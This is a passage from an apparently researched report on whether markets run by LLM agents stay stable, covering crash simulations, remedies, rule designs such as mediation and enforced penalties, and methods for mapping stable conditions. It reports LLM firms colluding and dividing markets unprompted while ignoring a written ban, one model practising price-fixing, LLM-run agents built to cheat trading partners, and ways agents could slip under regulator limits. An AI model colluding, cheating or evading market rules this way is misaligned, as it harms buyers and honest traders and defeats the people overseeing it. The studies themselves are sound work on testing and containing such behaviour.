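For the leveraged funds, κ is 0.4 if the price falls by 0.1% when every fund sells a dollar, and 0.8 if it falls by 0.2%. Under the formula, the initial 5% fall would grow to 8.3% in the first case and 25% in the second, compared with 7.7% and 12.7% in the table. The formula overstates the falls because it assumes that funds always have as much left to sell as they did at the start.

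In Kohli's full simulations, the multiplier contributed little. He ran a harsher version in which every agent had a risk check, prices moved in direct proportion to orders, and agents managed 20% of the market. Even then, the estimated κ was only 0.06, enough to make a fall about 6% larger. Most of the damage came from agents responding to the same signal at the same time, rather than from sales triggering more sales. The clients also had no debt, unlike the funds in the example, so they could keep their shares if their risk rules allowed it.

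Kohli then added the agents to real price histories. With 10% of the market, they deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points, from 39.7% to 48.3%. In 2008 they made the final low about 1.5 points shallower, because they sold early and bought again before the bottom. The real price falls already include the effects of automated selling at the time, so the replay may count some of those effects twice. Kohli also acknowledges that investors who anticipated the agents' sales could dampen their effect or profit by selling first.

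### Which remedies reduced extreme losses

Kohli tested each remedy against the same baseline with the same random events. The changes in extreme loss, with 95% margins of error, were:

| Remedy | Change in extreme loss |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% ± 5 |
| Much more personalised views | +6% ± 3 |
| Strong random noise in each agent's views | +12% ± 4 |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% ± 6 |
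| Capping agents' total trading on heavy days | −35% ± 4 |
| Giving agents different risk settings | −52% ± 6 |
| The last three remedies together | −63% ± 4 |

The remedies that made agents' opinions more varied did not reduce market-wide losses. Random noise did the most harm because it made agents trade constantly, which cost clients the equivalent of 2.26% a year. The remedies that spread out the selling did reduce market-wide losses, and combining all three had no measurable cost to clients.

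The best remedy depended on the risk rule. When every agent used a volatility target, giving them different settings cut extreme losses by 65%, while slowing their trading cut those losses by 19%. When every agent sold after a set loss, slower trading cut extreme losses by 34%, and different settings had no clear effect. Kohli's simplified theory had suggested the opposite, that slower trading would work better with volatility targets and different settings with the loss rule. The theory included only agents' reactions to price changes they cause themselves, but in the full model most volatility comes from other sources and affects every agent at once.

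The ranking of remedies is more reliable than the size of the losses. Two experiments appear to use the same baseline, but its extreme loss was 1.41% in one and 1.95% in the other, each averaged over three or four seeds. The combined remedy reduced losses by 59% to 70% under all 14 alternative sets of assumptions that Kohli tried. Still, these results come from one independent researcher's preprint, and nobody has yet compared the model with data on real AI advisers, because such data hardly exist.

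A more direct test, *Project Logos* (2026), is under way. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, announced it in June with the Bank of England and the Deutsche Bundesbank. The project will put LLM and rule-based portfolio managers in the same simulated market and examine what makes their decisions more or less correlated, including under stress. The BIS plans a proof of concept and a report. The project page lists the work as ongoing and gives no results, so the project is evidence that central banks are concerned, but it doesn't yet show how LLM investors behave.

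### Installing different models is not enough

A market can contain a balanced mix of models and still get most of its orders from one of them. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, simulated markets with 15 agents, five each from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. In 30 matched runs, they changed the wording of a company's layoff announcement and counted which agents traded in the round of the announcement.

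Mistral agents traded at 14.0% of their opportunities when the announcement was purely factual and at 74.7% when it was explanatory. Their share of all orders rose from 17.5% to 57.4%. These percentages imply that Mistral's orders rose from 21 to 112, while orders from the other two model families fell from 99 to 83. The agents as a group went from placing 54 more sell orders than buy orders to placing 55 more buy orders than sell orders.

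A change in which models trade doesn't always change the balance of orders. When Li and Bandyopadhyay reworded an announcement about issuing new shares, the proportion of orders from Qwen changed by 48 percentage points. But the surplus of sell orders rose only from 26 to 29, because the model families' responses offset one another.

A preregistered follow-up with six new events kept the facts identical and added one favourable and one unfavourable comment. This shifted an average of 21% of trading decisions from one family to another, and 14% in a repeat test with different wording. The same families gained in both tests for only three of the six events. A regulator therefore couldn't predict from the list of installed models which ones would dominate after a given piece of news. The models were small and at least two years old, and ample background orders kept prices nearly fixed in the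 layoff and share-issue experiments. None of the experiments, including the follow-up, estimated the effect on the accuracy of prices, so their evidence is limited to orders and doesn't extend to crashes.

### When variety helps and when it adds disorder

Variety is most useful when it puts buyers and sellers in the market at the same time. Li and Bandyopadhyay found that, under the original wording of the share-issue announcement, all-Mistral markets produced only buy orders and all-Qwen markets produced only sell orders. In mixed markets, all the orders were on one side in just four of 30 runs. In Johnson's experiments, opposing habits also helped when diverse models competed for scarce capacity, because they kept the agents from all seeking it at once.

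Variety helps less when the agents' mistakes have a common source. Models from ten companies can all be wrong together if they read the same false report, and models that disagree about every share can still sell together if they use the same risk rule. In some of Kohli's simulations, more independent opinions made market-wide losses slightly worse. Opposing trades in individual shares had absorbed some of the agents' common selling, but only because of the square-root rule for price changes. When Kohli made prices respond in direct proportion to orders, the effect of concentration was no longer distinguishable from zero.

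Disagreement can also cause trouble when agents have to predict one another. Mint's *Recall Black Monday?* describes a simulation by four European Central Bank economists in which investors decide whether to withdraw from a mutual fund. Even a calm investor can rationally withdraw early if they expect others to. Agents trained by Q-learning tended to all stay or all withdraw, and they sometimes withdrew from a sound fund. LLM agents didn't panic without reason, but they formed different beliefs about what the others would do, so only some withdrew and the total was hard to predict.

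When investors disagree, their withdrawals are unpredictable, so the fund has to hold more spare cash, which lowers its returns. But a fund can plan for this more easily than for a day when every investor leaves.

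## Rules that keep agent markets working

In Kohli's model, the remedies that reduced crashes were ones that spread out the selling without changing the agents' opinions. More generally, a designer can change what the market allows agents to do or what it costs them, or can instruct or train the agents to hold back. Market rules need an enforcer and the information to enforce them. Instructing or training agents can work without either, but it restrains only the agents that receive it.

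### A written ban and an enforced one

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches directly. In its experiment, two LLM firms sell several products in a repeated Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and total output determines the price. Lin and colleagues found in 2024 that such firms divide the products between them without communicating or being told to collude.

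The researchers ran this market under three regimes, 90 times each, using six pairings of models. The first regime had no rule. In the second, the firms' prompts included a ban on collusion. In the third, a public rulebook listed the penalties for collusion and the ways a firm could regain good standing. One program looked for evidence of collusion in the published market results, and another applied the penalties.

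Severe collusion occurred in 45 runs (50%) without a rule and in five (5.6%) with an enforced rule. The written ban made no reliable difference. A firm that ignores the ban still earns the profits of a divided market, whereas a penalty reduces those profits.

Firms might still get round the enforced rule. The study measures collusion mainly by how far firms specialise and how concentrated each product's market becomes. If both firms cut their output of every product by the same proportion, prices would rise but neither measure would change.

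Instructions sometimes work. In The Crash, telling all five Gemini firms to hold their prices prevented nearly all bankruptcies when buyers compared three firms. A model can also show restraint by default, as when Claude Opus 5.5 rejected the price-fixing that Opus 5 had practised. But in an open market, any seller can switch to a model that shows less restraint.

### Eighteen traders and eight sets of rules

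Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, tested a wider range of rules in a barter market. Their 18 agents all run on DeepSeek-V3, with six producing each of three goods. An agent loses 1 point of utility for each unit it makes. It gains 3 points for each unit it consumes of the other two goods but nothing from consuming its own, so it has to trade. Each agent can trade only with its seven to nine neighbours. When it receives an offer, it can accept, refuse, or take the goods and deliver nothing. The prompt instructs each agent to maximise its own utility and states that it has no obligation to cooperate.

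The market runs for 200 rounds. Hostile agents that always cheat join in rounds 51, 101 and 151, until they make up 16 of the 34 traders. Agents could send private and public messages in all eight conditions, and seven conditions added one rule each. The table shows the average honest agent's utility, added up over the rounds:

| Condition | What the rule does | Rounds 1–50, no hostile agents | Rounds 151–200, 16 hostile agents | All 200 rounds |
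|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program carries out trades for agents that want it | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Rewiring | Agents can drop neighbours and request new ones | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Regulator | A program warns, fines and then suspends offenders | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | No added rule | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Agents can sign deals with a 6-point penalty for breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
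| Reputation | Everyone sees a score based on past trades | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Courts | A victim pays 1 point to complain; a guilty trader pays 5 | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Sanctions | Any agent can pay 1 point to take 3 from another | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Under mediation, the agents first designed their own mediator. Each agent proposed what the mediator should do when both sides of a trade handed the deal over to it, and when only one did. The mediator could carry out the swap as offered, split the difference between unequal quantities, or cancel the trade. The agents then voted, and the winning design applied for the whole run.

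After that, each side of every trade decided whether to use the mediator. If both did, neither could cheat. The service was free, so only an agent that planned to cheat had a reason to refuse it. Agents used it for 57.8% of trades, and Ng and Shen report no cheating in the rest. They suggest that the option of mediation itself deterred cheating.

The payoffs may also explain why the market survived on messages alone. An agent that cheats on a one-unit swap keeps a good that it can't consume and could replace for 1 point. An honest swap earns 2 points, so an agent is worse off cheating if it loses even one later trade as a result, and every agent sees a lifetime record of its partners' behaviour. When nearly half of all traders in that market were hostile, honest agents earned only 11% less than at the start.

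That result need not conflict with *CoopEval* (2026), which Ng and Shen cite as finding that every tested model cheats when no mechanism is in place. *CoopEval* counts repeated play as a mechanism, and the barter market runs for 200 rounds.

Ng and Shen then attacked the mediated market with hostile agents run by the same language model, which they refined through six versions. The strongest version cut honest agents' utility by 13.3%, from 1,556 to 1,350. Trade continued, and honest agents' average utility stayed positive in every round, but they traded less with one another, making 1,367 such trades in rounds 51 to 100 instead of 1,912. Mediation protects a trade only once both agents agree to it, so wariness can still reduce trade.

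The researchers call mediation robust because the market was "bent but not broken". Their definition of robustness requires a comparison with the messages-only market under the same attack, but they didn't make that comparison. Since the messages-only market also survived the simpler hostile agents, the experiment doesn't show that mediation prevented a collapse.

### What one model and one network can show

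Each condition had a single run on its own random network, so a rule's score also depends on which agents happened to be neighbours. The first version of the LLM-run attackers raised honest agents' utility by 14.0%. Ng and Shen think these attackers gave honest agents more partners to trade with, but two runs might differ that much by chance. If so, chance could also explain the 13.3% loss and mediation's 15% lead over rewiring. It is less likely to explain why mediation's score was more than twice that of sanctions.

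Other models may also behave differently. Ng and Shen cite *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), where older kinds of LLM contributed 69% to 94% of what they could to a shared pot, while models trained to reason at length contributed 27% to 63%. A market of such models could have more cheating to contain, or their reasoning might make them more likely to recognize that cheating is unprofitable here.

The goods also make mediation look easy, because every unit of a good is identical and a program can check delivery by counting. In The Lemon Market, the dishonest sellers delivered a car every time, but it was worse than advertised. A mediator that only guaranteed delivery would not have stopped those sales.

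The experiment shows that a market of self-interested LLM agents can keep trading while nearly half its members cheat. Researchers would need many runs on the same set of networks to estimate how often such a market would keep trading and to rank the rules with any confidence.

### When penalties hurt honest traders

The eight conditions had almost reached their final ranking before the first hostile agent arrived. In the first 50 rounds, honest agents earned 41% less with sanctions than with messages alone, 35% less with courts, and 15% less with contracts. Unless these gaps are due to chance, the penalties were damaging ordinary trade.

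Ng and Shen attribute the poor results of sanctions and courts to agents leaving the punishing to others and avoiding the filing fee. But a rule that nobody uses should leave the market unchanged, so the agents must have penalized one another, traded less for fear of penalties, or both. Each point an agent spends on a sanction destroys four in total. If trade was otherwise unchanged, the average agent would have had to spend only about 0.65 points a round on sanctions to account for the whole gap between the markets with and without them.

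Contracts give more direct evidence that rules can discourage trade. Agents made 2,717 trades when contracts were available, compared with 12,563 when they had only messages. They created 4,817 contracts but rejected 30% of them or let them expire unanswered. They breached 21% of the 3,330 that came due. Ng and Shen blame the drop in trade on the risk of the penalty and the extra steps needed to complete a deal.

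The fall in trade overstates the harm, however. Honest agents' total utility was only 7% lower with contracts, so the remaining trades must have been larger or more useful on average. Mediation also led to a third fewer trades than messages alone, but 29% higher total utility. Contracts lowered honest agents' utility by 15% when nobody was hostile, but under attack their benefits roughly offset that loss by the final 50 rounds.

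A simple calculation shows why penalties can discourage honest trade. Suppose cheating on a deal gains an agent g, and the enforcer catches a cheat with probability q. The penalty must exceed g/q to deter cheating. If the enforcer also wrongly penalises honest agents with probability e, an honest deal carries an expected cost of at least

e × g/q

If an agent gains $100 by cheating and the enforcer catches half of all cheats, the penalty must be above $200 to deter cheating. If the enforcer also wrongly penalizes honest agents in 2% of deals, they lose about $4 a deal on average and will turn down any deal worth less than that to them.

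Mediation avoids false convictions because it punishes nobody, but its fee has to be low. In the barter market, an honest agent loses 1 point when it gives a unit to a cheat, and mediation prevents that loss. If one partner in 20 would cheat, and those partners refuse mediation, which cancels the trade, a fee above about 0.05 points per completed swap would take more from the agent than mediation saves it.

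Delays involve a similar trade-off. Spreading trades over five days made crashes milder in Kohli's simulation, and shares do not spoil while they wait to be traded. Goods in the barter market shrink by 20% at the start of each round, with the remaining quantity rounded down, so a trader with a single unit would lose it if a check delayed the trade until the next round.

### Taxes from a planner that learns

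Researchers used software to search for economic rules before LLM agents existed. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train a tax planner and the taxpayers together. The taxpayers are either four or ten agents that move around a small map, gather wood and stone, trade them for coins, and earn more coins by building houses. Skilled builders learned to buy materials and build, while the others learned to gather and sell.

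At the start of each of ten tax years, the planner sets a rate for each income bracket, and the revenue is shared equally. The agents learn to do as well as they can after tax, while the planner learns which rates produce the best outcome for society. Training can easily become unstable because each side keeps changing the other's problem. Zheng and colleagues therefore introduced labour costs and taxes gradually, and exposed agents to random tax rates before the planner began to optimise.

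Without taxes, productivity was highest and equality lowest. The researchers compared the planner with economist Emmanuel Saez's well-known formula, which sets tax rates according to how strongly incomes respond to them. The planner raised the product of equality and productivity by over 12% with four agents and by 8.6% with ten. With four agents, equality was at least 9% higher under the planner than under any alternative, which accounts for most of the gain.

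Saez's formula assumes that one taxpayer's response doesn't affect another's income. In the simulation, a higher tax on the best builder made it buy less wood and stone, which lowered prices and cut the incomes of poor gatherers outside its tax bracket. In an economy without such interactions, the planner's tax rates were nearly the same as the formula's.

High earners also learned to avoid tax by shifting income between years. If the rate is 40% on the first 100 coins and 10% on the rest, an agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 80 in tax. Earning all 200 in the second year reduces the tax to 50. This works only where rates fall as income rises, and the researchers did not see it under a version of the progressive US schedule. The planner still came out ahead, partly because it learned alongside the agents.

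*LLM Economist* repeats the idea with language models. One hundred workers choose their hours, and a planner running on the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, proposes tax rates. According to the abstract, the planner improves on Saez's approach, but in the detailed results it does worse. Its schedule raised welfare by 93% over US tax rates, while a Saez-style schedule raised it by 114%. The researchers found the Saez-style schedule by searching around the planner's solution, which gave it an advantage.

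The planner did better when it changed taxes less often. It reached 62% of the best welfare with eight-step tax years and 90% with 128-step years. Both runs had roughly 40 to 50 tax years, so the longer years probably helped by giving workers time to respond before the next change.

*LLM Economist* also let workers elect the planner. Such a vote can let a majority use rules meant to protect everyone to exploit the rest. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other and left the third about 25% worse off. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose and fell with the quality of each new policy.

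Neither project tests whether taxes can keep a market from collapsing. *LLM Economist* has no trade, and *The AI Economist* measures how well an economy performs but not whether it survives. The best evidence is still the yard-sale model, where redistribution prevents a single owner from emerging only if it is at least as strong as the advantage of the rich.

### Designs that exist only on paper

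Tomašev and colleagues propose auctions with equal budgets, an idea they take from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user receives the same amount of a special currency, which their agents use to bid for shared resources such as computing power or data access. The result counts as fair if no user would rather have another's purchases and leftover currency. If Ana spends 70 credits on computing time and keeps 30, while Ben spends all 100 on a dataset, the result is fair as long as neither wants to swap.

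Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent may still bid better. Their concern is justified, since the stronger model got better prices in Anthropic's marketplace even though everyone had the same budget. The auction also doesn't help people without an agent unless someone adds a way to represent them.

The special currency could also limit contact between the agent economy and the human one. If agents can't freely exchange it for dollars, a crash among them should spread more slowly. The limit would need close supervision, because agents could get around it by trading goods or accounts outside the official exchange. The limit could also cause a rush to sell, since an agent that expects the exchange to close has a reason to sell early. Tomašev and colleagues proposed both designs but didn't simulate either.

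Ruan (2026) offers a much more detailed plan in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*. Ruan argues that an agent which plans, carries out and evaluates its own work has nobody to check it. The plan would have separate bodies make the rules, do the work and judge the results, with a blockchain to record and enforce decisions. Agents would deposit tokens as a stake and lose some for breaking the rules, and dominant firms would pay higher taxes.

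The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and Ruan works for the foundation whose token it proposes. Its design includes more than 60 governing institutions, but only about eight appear in its worked example, a settlement between financial firms in different countries.

Ruan acknowledges that the paper gives no analytical basis for its tax rates or for the level of market concentration that would trigger action, and that a coalition of large firms could evade the penalties. The usual index of concentration adds up the squares of firms' market shares. A firm with 40% of the market contributes 0.16, but if its owner splits it into four firms with 10% each, they contribute only 0.04 in total.

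Ruan also writes that the token economy still needs agent-based simulation, including tests of crashes, coordinated exits and defaults that spread from one firm to another. These simulations come in the last of the research plan's three phases. Starting them earlier would be safer, because a fall in the token's price would reduce the value of every agent's stake at once, and a rule that then forced agents to sell or leave could make the fall worse.

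### What each rule depends on

| Approach | Information it needs | Who enforces it | How an agent might get round it | Simulated in these studies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions or training | None about other agents | The agent's developer or owner | Ignore the instruction or switch models | Yes |
| Mediation | The terms of the trade, and control of both goods | A neutral program | Refuse to use it, or deliver poor quality | Yes |
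| Contracts | Proof of delivery | A program or court | Refuse to sign, or exploit vague terms | Yes |
| Reputation and rewiring | Past trades and stable identities | Other traders | Build a good record and then cheat, or return under a new name | Yes |
| Regulator | Every agent's trades and output | A central program | Stay just below the limits | Yes |
| Courts and sanctions | A reliable record of who cheated | Victims and other traders | Threaten honest agents with complaints or fines | Yes |
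| Income tax | Each agent's income | The planner | Move income between years | Yes |
| Equal-budget auction | Which agents belong to which user | The auctioneer | Register one user several times | No |
| Separate currency | All exchanges with ordinary money | The exchange operator | Trade outside the exchange | No |
| Stakes and monopoly taxes | Violations and the true owners of firms | A blockchain program | Split a firm or form a coalition | No |

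When a regulator enforces precise limits, as in the barter market, agents can cheat while staying under them. This regulator acts when an agent cheats on more than 40% of its trades over five rounds, or cheats the same partner three times in that period. A productive agent that cheated on one trade in three, and cheated each partner no more than twice in five rounds, would trigger neither limit. The hostile agents in the main comparison were too simple to try this.

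Better limits would help only up to a point. According to Ng and Shen, *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that when contracts can't cover every situation, no mechanism can fully close the gap between what self-interested agents achieve and the best outcome for the group. Agents that also care about the group's welfare can close it, because they behave well even where no contract applies. Ng and Shen suggest adding such agents to a market with mediation, but haven't tried it.

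Restrained agents also need protection from unrestrained ones. In The Crash, firms that held their prices lost their customers to rivals. A legal minimum price would keep such firms in business, but buyers would pay higher prices, much as they would under a cartel.

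## Using many runs to map the stable conditions

Ng and Shen ran each set of rules only once, so their results can't show how often a market would survive hostile traders or how many more it could withstand. Answering those questions takes hundreds or thousands of carefully chosen runs.

### Definition, horizon and ranges

Researchers should define collapse before the first run, or they may later choose whichever measure gives the most striking result. For the three bakers, the definition could be "at least two bakers go bankrupt within 200 rounds". The time horizon strongly affects how many runs survive. If a market has a 1% chance of failing in each round, 37% of runs survive for 100 rounds but only 0.7% survive for 500. Recording the round in which each run fails lets researchers calculate survival for any shorter horizon from the same runs.

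Modelers choose a range for each parameter, such as price cuts of 1 to 41 cents and starting cash of $5 to $60. If half of all runs collapse, this may mean only that half of the chosen range lies on the side of a boundary where markets collapse.

### Grids and Latin hypercubes

Covering the ranges with a full grid, which tests every combination of a few levels of each parameter, can take too many runs to be practical. Ten parameters at five levels each make 9,765,625 settings. At one second per run, an ordinary computer would need 113 days to run each setting once and more than six years to run each with 20 seeds. With LLM agents at $45 a run, the lower of the two prices that *SimCity* implies, running each setting once would cost about $440 million.

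Latin hypercube sampling needs far fewer runs than a grid. It divides each parameter's range into as many intervals as there are settings to test, then places the settings so that every interval contains exactly one. With two parameters and 25 settings, a grid tests five values of each parameter and a Latin hypercube tests 25. If only price cuts affect the outcome, the grid runs just five different tests, each repeated five times. With ten parameters, 100 Latin hypercube settings can cover 100 values of each, while a grid with only two values of each needs 1,024 settings.

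Such a thin sample can still miss a dangerous region. A region that spans half the range of each of ten parameters fills only 1/1,024 of the space, so a thousand random settings have a 38% chance of missing it. A Latin hypercube would do little better, because it spreads the settings evenly over each parameter separately, not over their combinations. One remedy is to sample in stages. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) describes methods that add runs where more data would help most, which in a study of collapse is usually near the boundary between stable and collapsing markets.

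### How many seeds a setting needs

Repeating a setting with different seeds gives an estimate of its survival rate, but a few repetitions say little. If a market survives three runs out of three, its true survival rate could be as low as 37%, because three survivals in a row would still happen 5% of the time at that rate. The same calculation for longer unbroken records gives:

| Runs, all surviving | Lowest plausible survival rate (one-sided 95% bound) | Cost at $45 a run |
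|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | $135 |
| 10 | 74% | $450 |
| 20 | 86% | $900 |
| 59 | 95% | $2,655 |
| 125 | 97.6% | $5,625 |
| 299 | 99% | $13,455 |

So even 125 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 2.4%. The first row applies to Sonnet's three runs without a bankruptcy in The Crash.

Survival is hardest to estimate near the boundary, where about half of the runs fail. The margin of error there is about 22 percentage points with 20 seeds, 10 with 100 and 5 with 400. A large map will also contain some errors by chance. If the true survival rate were 90% at each of 1,000 settings, 20 seeds per setting would still produce about 11 settings where no more than 70% of runs survived. An isolated setting with low survival is therefore weak evidence of instability until more runs confirm it.

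Researchers can locate a boundary along one parameter by testing the midpoint of the range, keeping the half in which survival changes, and repeating. For the bakers, testing five midpoints with 20 seeds each would narrow a 40-cent range of price cuts to 1.25 cents in 100 runs, while testing the whole range at that spacing would take more than 600. The search can keep the wrong half by chance, because a setting with a 60% survival rate has a 13% chance that fewer than half of its 20 runs survive. The method also assumes that survival changes in only one direction as the parameter rises, which was not true of stability in Brock and Hommes's farm market.

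### Drawing the map before fitting the data

Economists often fit a model to data by adjusting its parameters until its output resembles, say, past unemployment. Bouchaud argues that they should draw the model's phase diagram first. He compares an economy to a substance that can be solid, liquid or gas. Well inside one of these phases, small changes in temperature or pressure make little difference, so rough values are good enough, but near a boundary even careful measurements may not let us predict what will happen.

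Suppose the data put R, the ratio of hiring speed to firing speed in Mark-0, between 0.85 and 0.95, and the critical value is 0.90. The fitted economy could end in nearly full employment or total collapse, and a modeller who looked only at the best-fitting value would miss this. The map also shows which parameters deserve the most effort. Mark-0 has nine parameters besides the number of firms, but Gualdi and colleagues found that R and the debt limit largely determine the kind of outcome, while the others mostly shift the boundaries between outcomes.

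For short-term questions, a good alternative is to start a model from detailed real data and run it only briefly, as the economist J. Doyne Farmer and collaborators have done. Bouchaud credits this approach with remarkable results for the UK economy in the months after the Covid lockdown, but finds it less convincing over long runs so far. Small errors in the parameters have more time to grow in a long run, so his case for mapping the stable conditions first is strongest for questions about long-term stability.

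After mapping the stable conditions, researchers should change the simulation's rules and repeat the mapping. When Gualdi and colleagues let hiring depend on a firm's financial health, the boundary between high and low unemployment remained, but unemployment changed gradually across it instead of jumping. The existence of a boundary is therefore a more robust result than the suddenness of the collapse. Replacing the language model in an LLM market also changes the rules, and the difference between Gemini's and Sonnet's firms in The Crash suggests that this can move the boundary.

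### Finding the combinations that matter

A map with two axes can't show ten parameters, so it helps to know which combinations of them change the outcome. Naumann-Woleske, Knicker and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration of the Parameter Space in Macroeconomic Models*, borrowed a method for this from systems biology. They run a model, change its parameters slightly, rerun it with the same seeds and measure how much the output has changed:

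loss = average of ½ × [(new output − old output) / typical output]²

The average covers all seeds, outputs and time steps. For small changes, the loss is approximately

½ × Σ Hᵢⱼ dᵢ dⱼ

where dᵢ is the change in the logarithm of parameter i, so 0.01 means about 1%. The numbers Hᵢⱼ form a matrix called the Hessian. Its eigenvectors are directions in parameter space, each a particular mix of changes, and the eigenvalue of each direction measures how strongly the output responds to it. Directions with large eigenvalues are "stiff" and those with small ones "sloppy".

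Suppose employment depends only on the ratio of hiring speed to firing speed. The loss is then ½c(d₁ − d₂)², where c is a constant, and the Hessian is

| | Hiring speed | Firing speed |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring speed | c | −c |
| Firing speed | −c | c |

Raising both speeds by the same percentage changes nothing, so that direction has an eigenvalue of 0. Raising one and lowering the other by the same percentage is the stiff direction, with an eigenvalue of 2c. Someone who varied one speed at a time would conclude that both matter equally and would miss that only their ratio matters.

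Naumann-Woleske and colleagues found a few stiff directions and many sloppy ones in Mark-0 and in several standard macroeconomic models. In Mark-0, all but two eigenvalues were about 100,000 times smaller than the largest. The distance needed for a given effect is proportional to the inverse square root of the eigenvalue, so a modeller would have to go about 300 times as far in the sloppiest direction as in the stiffest one. The stiff directions generally pointed towards the nearest boundary. The researchers also found that how much of their money households spend helps determine where the boundaries lie, which the earlier map had missed.

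The researchers turned this into a search procedure. At each point, it calculates the Hessian and chooses one of the two stiffest directions at random, favouring the one with the larger eigenvalue. It then takes a step that is longer where the output responds less, and starts again from the new point. The cost depends on the number of parameters:

| | Two parameters | 14 parameters |
|---|---|---|
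| Runs for one Hessian, with 20 seeds | 80 | 560 |
| Computing time for one Hessian | About 6 minutes | About 45 minutes |
| Runs for eight steps | 640 | 4,480 |
| Runs for a Latin hypercube to find all four regions | About 580 | Not measured |

With two parameters, the procedure therefore saved nothing. Naumann-Woleske and colleagues expect it to beat the Latin hypercube as the number of parameters grows, but they didn't test this. They write in their abstract that the method recovers all possible dynamics of unemployment, but the results with 14 parameters were less complete. One search missed full employment, and another never left the region of residual unemployment. They attribute this partly to the loss function, which compares two runs moment by moment. If crises arrive slightly earlier in one run, the loss can be large even if the economy behaves the same way.

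The method would be harder to use with commercial LLMs, whose answers can vary even when the seed is the same. Researchers would have to average over many runs to separate the effect of a small parameter change from this variation.

### Describing the failures in simple rules

Scenario discovery, which Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert set out in 2010, describes the failing runs in readable rules, such as "price cuts above 20 cents and starting cash below $10". The usual algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM). As *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* (Arzamasov 2019) explains, PRIM starts with a box that contains all the runs. At each step, it tries cutting a thin slice from either end of each parameter's range and makes the cut that leaves the box with the highest share of failing runs.

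A box's density is the share of its runs that fail, and its coverage is the share of all failures that it contains. Suppose the bakers' market collapses in 200 of 1,000 runs. A box with 180 runs, 150 of them failures, has a density of 83% and a coverage of 75%. Shrinking the box further might leave 100 runs, 95 of them failures, which raises density to 95% but lowers coverage to 48%. PRIM returns a series of such boxes, and an expert chooses among them.

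Another common algorithm, CART, divides the whole space into separate regions, whereas PRIM's boxes can overlap. Both can give unstable results when runs are scarce. If PRIM starts with 200 runs and removes 5% at a time, it chooses its first cut by comparing slices of ten runs each. Where the true failure rate is 20%, an estimate from ten runs has a standard error of 13 percentage points, so PRIM can easily cut in the wrong place.

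To reduce this problem, Arzamasov trains a random forest, a machine-learning model made of many decision trees, on the real runs. The forest predicts the outcomes of many more settings, and PRIM then works on those predictions. This cut the number of simulation runs needed by 75% on average. The tests used simulations of an electrical grid and 32 mathematical functions, so the reduction for a market of adaptive agents could be quite different.

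Boxes also fit diagonal boundaries badly. Suppose hiring and firing speeds each range from 0 to 1 and the economy collapses when their ratio is below 0.9. The failing settings form a triangle, and a box that contains only failures can cover at most half of it. If the modeller gives PRIM the ratio as an extra variable, the single rule "ratio below 0.9" describes the whole region. Stiff directions can suggest which combinations of parameters to add.

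### Dividing up the variance

Variance-based sensitivity analysis measures how much of the variation in outcomes comes from each parameter. Score each run 1 if it collapses and 0 if it survives. A parameter's first-order index is

variance of the average score across the parameter's values / total variance of the scores

Suppose the bakers' market collapses only when price cuts are large and starting cash is low, and each condition holds in half the runs, independently of the other. A quarter of the runs collapse, so the total variance is ¼ × ¾ = 3/16. The average score is ½ with large price cuts and 0 with small ones, and the variance of those two averages is 1/16. Price cuts therefore account for a third of the variance on their own, and starting cash for another third. The remaining third comes from the two acting together.

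A modeller who started with small cuts and ample cash and changed only one of them at a time would see no collapse and might conclude that neither matters. Avoiding this mistake takes more runs: a standard method needs n × (P + 2) runs for P parameters, where n is often in the thousands, so ten parameters with n = 1,000 take 12,000 runs. The sensitivity indices it produces also depend on the chosen parameter ranges, and they don't show where the boundary between stability and collapse is. In 2021, Naumann-Woleske and colleagues noted that such methods were not yet widely used in macroeconomic agent-based modelling.

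### Slow recovery as a warning

A system near a tipping point often recovers slowly from small disturbances, which researchers call critical slowing down. For example, when stallholders choose between two markets, a small imbalance in the crowd shrinks to βa/2 of its size each day. It falls below a tenth of its original size in four days at βa = 1, but takes 22 days at βa = 1.8, close to the threshold of 2. Gualdi and colleagues found something similar in Mark-0, where unemployment at the critical R drifts like a random walk, with large, slow swings.

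The usual measure is autocorrelation, the correlation between one step's deviation from normal and the next. *Human Values Matter* (2026) applied it to the population of a simulated community of LLM agents. The autocorrelation was 0.985 under one set of values and 0.958 under another, which the researchers interpret as a difference in distance from a tipping point. If a fixed fraction of each deviation carries over to the next step, half of a disturbance remains after 46 steps in the first case and after 16 in the second. Small differences in autocorrelation can therefore matter, but they are hard to measure. In a single series of 100 steps, the standard error at 0.958 is about 0.03, slightly larger than the difference between the two autocorrelations.

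Autocorrelation can also rise when no tipping point is near. If bad news starts to come in long spells, deviations last longer even though the market recovers as quickly as before. A slow trend that the researcher hasn't removed also raises autocorrelation. Looking back only at runs that collapsed is misleading too, because a run that drifted towards failure by chance will look as if it had been recovering slowly.

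The signal can also fail to appear before a collapse. A sudden large shock can make a market collapse even if it had been recovering quickly. Near their tipping point, the stallholders overshoot from one side to the other each day, so their autocorrelation falls towards −1, and someone waiting for it to rise towards 1 would miss the danger.

An ensemble lets researchers count these errors. They can calculate the signal in runs that stay well inside the stable region and see how often it gives a false alarm. Suppose it gives a false alarm in 10% of stable markets and correctly flags 80% of markets about to collapse. If 2% of markets are about to collapse, only about one alarm in seven is correct.

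### Long runs, starting points and population size

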